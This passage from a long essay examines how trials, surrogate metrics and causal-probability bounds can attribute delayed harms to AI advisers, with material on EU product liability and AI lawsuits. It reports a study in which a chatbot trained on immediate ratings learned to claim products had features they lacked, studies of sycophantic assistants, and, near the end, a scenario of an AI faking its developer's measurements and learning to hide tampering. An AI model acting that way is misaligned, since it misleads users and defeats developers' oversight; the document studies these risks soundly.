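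### A harm to one person in 10,000

An adviser can help most people and still seriously harm a few. Suppose the shop adviser sometimes overlooks that a loan is secured on the owner's home, which raises the share of owners who lose their homes within a year from 1 to 2 in 10,000. If a million shops use the adviser, 100 more owners lose their homes each year.

For rare events, the variance of the outcome is almost equal to its rate, so the earlier formula becomes

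n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, this gives 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 people in each group. Even with groups this large, the developer would be comparing about 24 cases with 47. A developer that tests for 100 different harms at the 5% level would get about five false alarms. A test strict enough to avoid them needs about 560,000 people per group.

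Agweyu and colleagues conclude that their language model was safe, and independent reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to it. That is good evidence against a common, obvious harm. But 14 patients in the group with the model and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital, and the interval for the odds ratio, 0.30 to 1.94, includes a near doubling of the odds. If a harm normally affects 1 patient in 10,000, half a case would be expected in a group of that size, or one case if the model doubled the risk.

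Very large deployers have enough users for such trials. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomized tests of seven AI applications at an online retailer, each with 30,000 to 13 million subjects. Few hospitals, universities or regulators could assemble groups that large without a deployer's help.

But a retailer can measure sales in its own records, whereas a deployer's records don't show whether a user later lost a home or died. Deployers would need to link their users to court or health records, or ask the users themselves, and people who are harmed may be the least likely to answer. In the Kenyan clinics, researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the model and 29 in the other, a difference of about 65 per 10,000. One undiscovered death among those extra 65 would be enough to hide a doubling of the death rate from 1 to 2 per 10,000.

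### Credit for a system no longer in use

MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares it with the newer version 2.1 on past images. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers hardly changed (44.5% compared with 45.0%). This gives some reason to think the trial's late result still applies to the newer version, though radiologists may respond differently to the new scores.

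Language models change faster and in more ways. The Kenyan business owners used GPT-4, and the clinicians used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Both are several generations older than the models that Bansal and colleagues tested on their simulated wholesaler. If bad advice caused the harm, it is reasonable to treat the old results as a lower limit on how well newer models would do, since they give better advice. But if the weaker owners lost money because they chose the wrong suggestions from a mixed list, a more persuasive model could make things worse.

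A developer could freeze the adviser for the length of the trial, but might then measure a product that nobody will use afterwards. If the developer keeps updating the adviser, the trial measures a sequence of products. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open challenge for online platforms. Participants in their workshop noted that some systems change even without new releases, because they learn from the data they collect. They also noted that keeping the two groups' data separate can make the tested system differ from the one that eventually launches.

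Suppose the first version of the adviser would raise survival by 4 percentage points over a full year, and the second version, which replaces it in July, would lower it by 2. If the effects build up evenly, the trial shows a gain of 1 point. A developer that keeps the second version because of this result is keeping a harmful product. The result does correctly measure the effect of the developer's service for that year, including its updates, which may be what a shop owner choosing a subscription wants to know. It predicts next year's effect only if the next updates are as good as the last ones.

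The developer could also decide by coin toss which shops receive each update. Each update would then have its own comparison group, but a single update would have a smaller effect than the whole service. If twelve monthly updates together add the 4 points, each adds a third of a point, and detecting that takes about 450,000 shops, 144 times as many as the basic trial. The developer would also have to keep supporting old versions for a year.

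The comparison group can disappear too. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which the Chinese company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to some of 5,940 customer service agents. All agents got it the day after the trial ended, so nobody can compare agents with and without it a year later. Even a group that a developer keeps on the old system may find AI elsewhere. Before the Kenyan business trial began, 36% of the owners used ChatGPT at least once a week. A similar trial today would mostly measure what a specialized adviser adds to the AI that owners already have, which is probably a smaller effect.

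### When rival shops use the same adviser

Small trials largely avoid interference because the participants rarely meet. Otis and colleagues recruited 640 business owners across a country of over 50 million people, so they think it unlikely that stronger businesses in the trial took customers from weaker ones. The retailer's tests also treated only a small fraction of the platform's users. Otis and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if AI advice becomes common. Businesses might then adopt similar practices and compete harder on price, which would lower profits, or good practices might spread and benefit everyone.

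A successful adviser loses this protection. Suppose it raises a shop's chance of survival by 4 percentage points by attracting customers. Suppose also that every shop in town, advised or not, loses up to 3 points, in proportion to the share of its rivals that have the adviser.

| Share of shops with the adviser | Change for advised shops | Change for other shops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | +4 | 0 | 4 |
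| Half | +2.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Almost all | +1 | −3 | 4 |

A trial that assigns advice to individual shops would show a 4-point effect at every stage, so the developer would not see that the benefit to the town had shrunk to 1 point. To find the error, the developer has to compare towns with different shares of advised shops, as Crépon and colleagues did in their study of French job seekers.

Interference is a smaller worry in most of the medical trials, because one woman's mammogram has little effect on another woman's cancer. The stroke researchers randomized whole hospitals, so doctors who worked together were assigned to the same group.

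### A trial that could settle the question

A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, will last long enough to measure outcomes months away. It gives some small firms a year of access to generative AI tools, along with nine months of free consulting, and surveys participating firms 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after a workshop. The results could show whether such a package helps, but not whether a particular adviser was responsible.

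A more decisive trial would assign whole towns, giving the adviser to every participating shop in half of them and to none in the other half. Most of the competing shops in each town would have to take part. The basic comparison needs about 3,100 shops, but the number rises to about 4,300 shops in 216 towns if each town contributes 20 shops and 2% of the variation in survival lies between towns. The researchers would record every version of the adviser, check official business registers for closures after one and two years, and withhold the adviser from the comparison towns until the trial ends.

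To measure interference, they could add 108 towns where a random half of the shops get the adviser, then compare the other half with shops in the untreated towns. This comparison would detect a loss among the unadvised shops only if it were about 5 percentage points or more. Detecting a smaller loss would require many more towns.

The main result, for the policy as a whole, would have an interval of about 2.8 points on either side. An estimate near 4 points would rule out zero and show that a trial can attribute a late outcome to an adviser. An estimate near zero would rule out a 4-point gain and strongly support the skeptics' view of routine advice. An estimate near 2 points would rule out neither zero nor a 4-point gain, and the researchers would need about four times as many shops to find out whether the gain was real.

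## Whether early results point the same way as late ones

A developer who can't wait two years for a trial in 216 towns could test two versions of the adviser for two weeks and keep the one that looks better. This works if the early and late effects have the same sign. The sign is enough to choose between versions, but to credit the adviser with a share of the surviving shops, the developer also needs to know the size of the late effect.

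Most of the evidence comes from online platforms. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Most tests last three days to three months, but a few last a year or more.

### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, with 1,098 arms (groups of members given the same version). For each arm, they measured the effect on a daily outcome, averaged over 63 days. They also predicted that effect from the first 14 days, using a surrogate index built only from earlier values of the same outcome. The prediction and the 63-day result led to the same conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time.

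The prediction was less good at finding improvements. It identified only 65% of the versions that were significantly better at 63 days and therefore worth launching. This share is the recall. Of the versions that the prediction would have launched, 79% were significantly better at 63 days, which is the precision. (The abstract calls both figures recall, but the results section gives 79% as precision.)

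Because most new versions make no detectable difference, early predictions can have a high rate of agreement with late results and still miss about a third of the improvements. Suppose 80 of 1,000 versions are better at 63 days, and the early prediction correctly identifies 52 of them, misses 28 and wrongly selects 14 others. Launch decisions based on it would be right in 958 cases. A developer who rejected all 1,000 versions without testing any would be right in 920 cases but would find none of the improvements.

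The Netflix figures are slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues also report that 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the predictions were not significant. Those shares differ by 7.5 points, so the predictions could match the results at most 92.5% of the time.

Missing some gains may be acceptable, because a company that runs two-week tests can run up to four times as many. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more tests would make up for the missed gains, if the extra ideas are as good as the others and the gains add up. Following the prediction would not have led to the launch of any version that was significantly worse at 63 days.

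Predicting the 63-day average from the first 14 days was easier than predicting whether a shop survives. The 63-day average includes those 14 days, and both results come from the same people. If one group happens to contain more keen viewers, both of its results rise, so part of the agreement comes from chance differences between the groups. The late outcome is also the same measure as the early one, taken over a few more weeks.

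A shop closes only once, so the closest early version of the outcome is whether it survives the first month. If 20% of shops close over a year at a steady rate, about 1.8% close in the first month. An adviser that cuts the yearly figure to 16% cuts the monthly one to about 1.4%. Detecting that monthly difference takes about 32,000 shops, ten times as many as detecting the yearly one. The experts at the workshop also said that the early version of an outcome can predict the late one poorly for infrequent, one-time events, such as travel bookings.

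### Where the sign changes

Most participants in that workshop, who came from 15 platforms and 4 universities, didn't consider sign reversals a common problem. In their August 2026 paper, Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who could not find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. This is a demanding definition of a reversal, though. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting the early effect and an independent 30% chance of detecting the late one, both results will be significant in only 9% of real reversals.

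The experts named three areas where reversals are more likely: content quality, heavy monetization in games, and pricing tests where customers book different numbers of days ahead. For example, a game that pushes players to spend may earn more this month but lose those players later. The best-documented reversals concern content quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier workshop where some of them were reported.

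| Change | Early effect | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality filters | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

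The early effects are small, and neither paper reports the size of the late ones. For the Facebook filters, Cunningham and colleagues rely on an internal company document for the first month and on a 2023 book for the two-year result. But the three cases fit a plausible explanation, that poor content attracts clicks at first and people gradually learn to come back less. An experiment on the search engine Bing found a similar pattern. When researchers deliberately made the results less relevant, users worked harder to refine their searches, then lost confidence and returned less often. An analyst who counted searches might at first have mistaken the extra searching for success.

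Most changes to the shop adviser affect the quality of its advice. Reversals may be more common among these changes, even if they are rare across all platform experiments.

### Effects that grow for a year

An early effect can also have the same sign as the late effect and still predict it poorly. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. For 21 months, listeners were randomly assigned to hear more or fewer ads between songs. The group with the fewest ads heard about 2.7 an hour, and the group with the most heard about 5.0.

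More ads reduced listening in both the first month and the last. But the effect grew for 12 to 15 months, until it was about three times as large as a month-long test would have shown. By the end, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months. So even for a single change, how long to wait depends on the outcome being measured.

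An effect that grows over time can reverse a decision. Suppose discounting immediately brings a shop 1% more sales from bargain hunters. Regular customers also learn to wait for the next sale, which costs the shop 0.7% of sales in the first month and 2.1% after a year. The net effect goes from +0.3% in the first month to −1.1% after a year, although neither of the two effects changes sign.

Some effects shrink instead. Sigerson and colleagues report that a badge feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. A developer who judged each change by its early effect would overestimate the badges' later effect nearly threefold and count only a third of the harm from Pandora's ads.

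The Pandora researchers also estimated the effect without randomizing, using 18 million listeners who got the usual number of ads. A simple comparison suggested that an extra ad per hour reduced listening by 3.5%, compared with the true 2.1%. Adjusting for age, location and past listening should have reduced the error, but it raised the estimate to 6.3%. A method that relied on differences in advertisers' demand between cities and age groups gave 11.5%. One likely reason for the overestimates is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads and hear fewer per hour.

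The observational methods suggested that more ads led to fewer paid subscriptions, but in the experiment each extra ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points. Goli and colleagues note that the wrong answer would have been easy to believe, since annoyed listeners might think less of the whole service. Waiting longer would not have fixed the error, because it came from the lack of randomization. A developer who uses ordinary business records to learn how early measures relate to survival could make the same mistake.

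A test at *The Boston Globe* had a better result. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) studied which digital subscribers the newspaper should offer a discount. They predicted long-term revenue from six months of revenue and reading data, then used the predictions to derive a rule for offering discounts. The rule did about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue, and better than one based on short-term measures alone. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from relying on the predictions, though Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power.

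### Which experiments run long enough

The workshop's experts admitted that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. They suspected that reversals are overrepresented in the published literature because surprising results are more interesting. But the way companies choose which experiments to continue could also hide reversals. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction. If they then release a successful new version to everyone, they have no comparison group left to reveal harm it does a year later.

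Companies also tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes and stop obviously bad versions quickly, so they know less about whether early losses turn into gains than about whether early gains last. The experts' view that reversals are rare deserves weight because they have seen many unpublished experiments. But that view is based on experiments that companies chose to continue, most of which measured how people used a product, not what happened in their lives.

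### An assistant that pleases and misleads

Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may pose a similar problem. One important difference is that developers often train assistants on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People usually give these ratings right after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. A shop owner who gives the coat advice five stars in March doesn't yet know how the sale went.

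Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether this delay matters. Their chatbot advised shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the rater sees a simulated result of the purchase before giving a rating. In both cases, a larger language model played the shopper and gave the ratings.

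In their simulations, training on immediate ratings made satisfaction rise steadily while the real value of the advice fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of the two versions. Value is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

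| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to avoid the chatbot that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The platform experiments don't rule out this problem, because they mostly compare ordinary product changes rather than systems trained to raise a rating.

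The study shows that such a gap can occur but not how often it does. The purchases were imaginary, the models were small, and participants learned the result within minutes. Whether a purchase was good depended on a single fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Showing a shop owner a simulated December would remove the adviser's incentive to sound too optimistic in March, because what the adviser says about the future doesn't affect the simulation. But if the simulation is wrong about how discounts affect survival, the adviser will learn the same error.

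### Asking users again later

Several recent studies followed real users for days or weeks, with mixed results. In two of them, researchers asked similar questions early and late, and the chatbot group scored higher both times. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were more willing to recommend it than a control group was to recommend its own activity. The gap was 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 after two weeks. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 62% of chatbot users reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19% of a control group. Among those who replied a week later, the figures were 56% and 23%.

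Early and late results agreed less when the late measure was something other than people's opinion of the chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more, but this advantage faded over a month and brought no lasting benefit to wellbeing.

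Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found effects in opposite directions. Their main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned these participants an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the affirming AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

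That difference is small, and the researchers found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others. They also chose topics where the user might be about to act unwisely, so that flattery could do harm. Still, when 500 other people tried all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. A developer who trained on that preference would favor the style that left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

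Evidence from everyday use is suggestive but weaker. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The researchers could see such outcomes only when the user mentioned them in the same conversation, so they don't know how most of the highly rated advice turned out.

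*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to ask users for a rating after a conversation with an assistant and again when a related email appeared, about 44 hours later on average. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it no longer existed. The study had only eight participants, and trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045), so chance could explain the result.

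Trust can drop a lot without changing which assistant people rate highest. If every assistant loses half a star after two days, the ranking stays the same. To test whether early ratings favor the wrong assistant, researchers have to randomly assign people to different assistants and compare the assistants on both early and late results, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether heavy use of a chatbot caused an outcome. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week study in which the type of chatbot people got had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use it more did worse. People who were already unhappy may have used it more.

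### How to find out

None of the studies of chatbots and assistants followed a financial, health or business outcome for a year. To find out how often early results mislead, a developer could randomly pick 60 of its planned changes to the adviser and keep a holdout for each until the end of the year, whatever the early results. If the effect of one change in 20 reverses, a sample of 60 will include at least one reversal about 95% of the time. The developer should measure early effects in one half of the shops and late effects in the other, so that the same chance differences between shops can't make the early and late results agree.

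Sixty trials require about 190,000 shops if each change raises or lowers survival by 4 percentage points, and about 3 million if each changes it by 1 point. A group of developers could pool their trials, or estimate how closely early and late effects are related across all the changes without determining the sign of each change's effect.

A smaller study could test for the danger that RLHS revealed. The developer would train the adviser on owners' immediate ratings, save five versions during training, and randomly assign shops to them for a year. With about 7,800 shops, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point difference in survival between any two versions. If survival rises with ratings up to the last version, the developer can use owners' ratings to guide that much training without waiting a year. If survival peaks at the second version while ratings keep rising,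 further training on ratings is doing harm, and the developer needs another year-long trial before training past that version.

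## Whether an average effect can settle a single case

Suppose a developer runs a perfect trial of one piece of advice. The developer randomly chooses which of a million similar shops the adviser tells to discount their winter coats. No shop takes customers from another, and the developer finds out what happened to every one. By the end of the year, 30% of the advised shops have closed, compared with 20% of the others. The advice has raised the closure rate by 10 percentage points, with almost no margin of error. But even this trial can't settle whether the advice was to blame for the closure of any particular shop that received it.

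### Can Lipitor cause diabetes, and did it cause hers?

Dawid and Musio (2021) explain why in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. Like Holland, they separate the effects of causes, which a trial measures, from the cause of an effect, which the owner wants to know.

One example is a lawsuit that more than 3,000 women brought against Pfizer in 2014, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court found that they hadn't established general causation for doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg. It was willing to consider the 80 mg dose, but it found no proof of specific causation in the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

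A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor can estimate her risk of diabetes by comparing the rates among people who take it and people who don't. If she takes it and then develops diabetes, she still doesn't know whether the drug caused it.

Courts often apply a "but for" test, for example by asking whether a patient would have stayed healthy but for a drug she took. Someone first has to decide what to hold fixed in the imagined world without the drug, a choice Dawid and Musio call "a matter of imagination rather than science". They describe American states that sued tobacco companies for concealing the dangers of smoking, to recover the extra cost to their health services. Had the companies published what they knew, more people would have quit and lived longer, and their care might have cost more in total. The states' claim makes sense only if one imagines people living exactly as long as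 they did but in better health.

The owner has to define the outcome just as carefully. Every shop closes eventually, so the question is whether this one would still have been open at the end of December.

### From one third to one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. For the shops, it is

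PN = P(C(0) = 0 | A = 1, C = 1)

A is 1 if the shop got the advice, and C is 1 if it closed. C(0) is the value C would have had without the advice, so it is 0 if the shop would have stayed open.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what a randomized trial reveals about this number. If p₁ is the closure rate with the advice and p₀ the rate without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

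With rates of 30% and 20%, the lower limit is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third, and the upper limit is 0.3 / 0.3, or one. The range is this wide because very different groups of shops would produce the same trial result:

| Per 100 shops | Advice saves no shop | Advice saves some | Advice saves as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close only if advised | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Close only if not advised | 0 | 14 | 20 |
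| Close either way | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Stay open either way | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Probability of necessity | 10/30 = 33% | 24/30 = 80% | 30/30 = 100% |

In every column, 30 shops close with the advice and 20 close without it. A larger trial would measure those rates more precisely, but it would not show which column is right.

The probability equals one third only if the advice never saves a shop that would otherwise close. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It may be reasonable for a poison, but it is doubtful for business advice, because a sale that ruins one shop's margins may bring in just enough cash for another to pay its rent. In the Kenyan business trial, the adviser appeared to help stronger businesses and harm weaker ones, and its effect may also have varied within each group.

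The range is even wider when the adviser does good on average. If 16% of advised shops close and 20% of unadvised shops do, the probability of necessity for an advised shop that closed can be anything from zero to one. Out of every 100 advised shops, the adviser may have caused none of the 16 closures, or it may have caused all 16 while saving 20 other shops, so a developer can't use a good average result to dismiss an owner's complaint.

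### What can narrow the range

The first thing to check is whether the owner followed the advice. If the shop never held a sale, a sale can't have closed it. This check takes little effort and can matter a great deal, because people often don't follow an AI system's advice, as the Kenyan clinic trial showed.

Combining the trial with records of ordinary use, in which owners choose for themselves whether to use the advice, can also narrow the range. Suppose 100 of 200 shops use the advice and 24 of them close, compared with 32 of the 100 that don't. According to the trial, 20% of all the shops, or 40, would close if none of them used it. Those 40 include the 32 non-users that closed, so only 8 of the users would have closed without the advice. Since 24 users closed, the advice was necessary for at least 16 of those closures. The probability of necessity is therefore at least two thirds, even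 though users closed less often than non-users.

Tian and Pearl give a more extreme example with invented numbers. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 without it, so the drug's probability of necessity in a given death could be as low as 12.5%. But in ordinary use, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. By the same reasoning as for the shops, the drug was necessary for every death among its users. The method requires the trial and the records to describe the same population, and small errors in the rates can change the answer a lot.

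#### Knowing what kind of shop it was

Covariates, the characteristics a shop had before the advice, can also help. Suppose half the shops in the trial had less than a month's rent in cash. Among these, 50% close with the advice and 20% without it. Among the rest, 10% close with it and 20% without it. The averages are still 30% and 20%, but the probability of necessity for a cash-poor shop is now at least (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 60%. For a shop with more cash, the lower limit is zero.

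Dawid and Musio show that this information helps even if nobody knows how much cash the closed shop had. Five sixths of the advised shops that closed were short of cash, so the lower limit for a shop whose cash position is unknown is 5/6 × 60%, or 50%. This limit is higher than one third because the advice helps one group and harms the other, a difference not visible in the overall average.

#### Following the chain of events

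An investigator can also trace the steps between the advice and the closure. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, calculated how much such tracing can prove. In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, and one child, Ann, takes it and is healthy. The probability that she is healthy because of the medicine is between 50% and 100%. If the medicine works through a long chain of similar steps, and an investigator confirms that every step occurred, the lower limit rises only to 58%.

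Some causal chains are more informative. Suppose the discount advice does harm only through a clearance-sale contract that owners can get only through the adviser. An eighth of the advised owners sign it, and all of their shops close. The other shops close 20% of the time, so the average closure rate with the advice is again 30%. If a closed shop had signed, the probability of necessity is 80%, because a fifth of such shops would have closed anyway. If it hadn't signed, the probability is zero. Dawid and colleagues prove that, for these closure rates, evidence of this kind can't raise the lower limit above 80%. Evidence about the intermediate steps can therefore rule out the advice as the cause of a closure, but it can't prove that the advice was the cause.

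Evidence from the middle of a causal chain can be more useful than evidence from near its start for judging whether the first event caused the last. In a row of 121 dominoes, suppose the first and last have fallen, and each domino's fall raises the chance that the next one falls from 0.5% to 99.5%. The probability that the first domino brought down the last is at least 46%. Learning that the second domino fell barely changes this minimum, because it was already expected to fall. Learning that the middle one fell raises the minimum to just over 50%. Similarly, for a shop that got advice in March and closed in December, the summer accounts may be more useful than proof that the sale took place.

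These results assume that the whole effect passes through the recorded steps and that nothing else influences two successive steps. An owner's poor health could violate the second assumption by affecting both the summer accounts and the closure. Dawid and colleagues conclude that covariates usually narrow the range more than intermediate steps do. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to narrow the range when an analyst knows only part of the causal structure.

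### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose the adviser persuades the owner to take a loan that the shop can't repay, and the landlord ends the lease in the same month. Either event alone would have closed the shop by December. Under the "but for" test, neither event caused the closure, because the other would have closed the shop anyway. The test therefore implies that nothing closed the shop, which is absurd.

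Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the probability that the action would have produced the outcome in a case where neither occurred. In the original trial, between 12.5% and 37.5% of the unadvised shops that stayed open would have closed had they received the advice. This measure can reflect the danger of a loan even when something else would have closed the shop anyway. But it describes what the loan would do to shops that stayed open without it, so it still doesn't divide the blame for this shop's closure.

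Dawid and Musio think nobody has a mature general theory of such cases. They note that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern tried to define "the actual cause" formally and admitted that the result wasn't fully satisfying. Shapley values produce a division, but it follows from a rule of fairness and a model of what each combination of events would have done.

### How courts decide without certainty

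In many civil cases, the person suing has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which means that the harm is more than twice as common with the product as without it. If the comparison is free of confounding, the probability of necessity, which is the probability that someone who used the product and was harmed would have escaped the harm without it, is at least 1 − 1/(relative risk). A relative risk above 2 therefore guarantees a probability above one half.

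*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the probability of necessity is below 50%. The relative risk for the shops is 30/20, or 1.5, and the probability of necessity could still be 80% or more. If the trial were the only evidence, the owner would probably lose, but only because the burden of proof is on the owner.

A fixed threshold also makes the amount companies pay jump sharply. Suppose a product never prevents the harm. If its relative risk is 1.9, it causes 47% of the cases among its users, and its maker pays for none of them. If its relative risk is 2.1, it causes 52%, and its maker pays for all of them.

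#### Presumptions in the new European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revises the rules on defective products and counts software as a product. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain situations:

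- If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

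The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union, says courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. It adds that national law often requires a high degree of probability, but that in difficult cases the standard is "likely" instead. One example it gives of a difficult case is a claim that would require someone to explain how an AI system works internally.

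Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could be treated as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to infer causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

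These rules let courts use evidence about a group to decide an individual case. When the facts remain uncertain, they determine who pays, so a company may pay for harm its product didn't cause. That can be a reasonable way to share the risk, since the company keeps the logs and understands the product better than its users do. But the judgments are legal compromises, and a developer who used every one as a correct training label could penalize the system for harm it didn't cause.

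The directive wouldn't help our shop owner much. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data, so the closure of a business isn't enough by itself. The owner could still sue under national law, for example for breach of contract. For the harms the directive does cover, the right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

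### A lawsuit over a tapering schedule

American courts are now receiving many claims against AI companies. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in mid-October 2026.

Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier in the year, sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off her anti-seizure medication. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she reduced her dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg a day to zero. As of that report, on October 28, no court had tested the claim that the taper contributed to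 her death.

A claim like this has at least two causal links. The first is whether the person would have stopped the drug without the chatbot's schedule. The conversations may be good evidence of this, because they could show whether the person had already decided to stop and whether the chatbot encouraged the plan or warned against it. The second is whether stopping the drug caused the death, since people with epilepsy can also die from seizures while taking medication. This is a medical question that can't be answered from the chat logs.

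A chain of two causal links can have a probability below 50% even if each link's probability is above 50%. By a rule that Dawid and colleagues prove for successive steps, if the links are independent and each has a 70% probability, the probability that the first event caused the last is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. An AI system's advice usually affects outcomes through a person's decisions, so many claims about late harms will have this structure.

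### Training on failures that come to light late

Developers can train an AI on failures they discover late, even if no court ever considers them. In the 2022 reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano imagined an AI that writes software and learns to fake the measurements its developer uses to judge it. The developer finds out much later, perhaps by talking to users or noticing that they haven't come back. The developer then labels those incidents as examples of what not to do and adds them to the training data.

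Christiano pointed out that this could teach the system either never to tamper with the measurements or never to tamper in a way that the developer will eventually discover. Both lessons fit the labeled examples equally well. A system that learned the second would have a long-term goal of avoiding later discovery, even though the developer wanted it only to do short tasks. A participant in the discussion objected that hiding everything would be very hard even for a highly capable AI, and that businesses would react once tampering cost them money. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably cost them something, but thought they could often train away the visible problem without fixing its cause.

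The sample of traced failures is biased even if the system doesn't try to hide anything. Suppose the shop adviser's advice causes 100 shops to close each year. Fifty close because it misread a loan agreement, and the signed documents let the developer trace 40 of them. The other fifty close because frequent sales taught regular customers to wait for the next one, and the developer traces only 2. Loan errors account for 95% of the traced failures but only half of the closures. If training fixes the loan problem completely, traced failures fall from 42 to 2, but closures fall only from 100 to 50.

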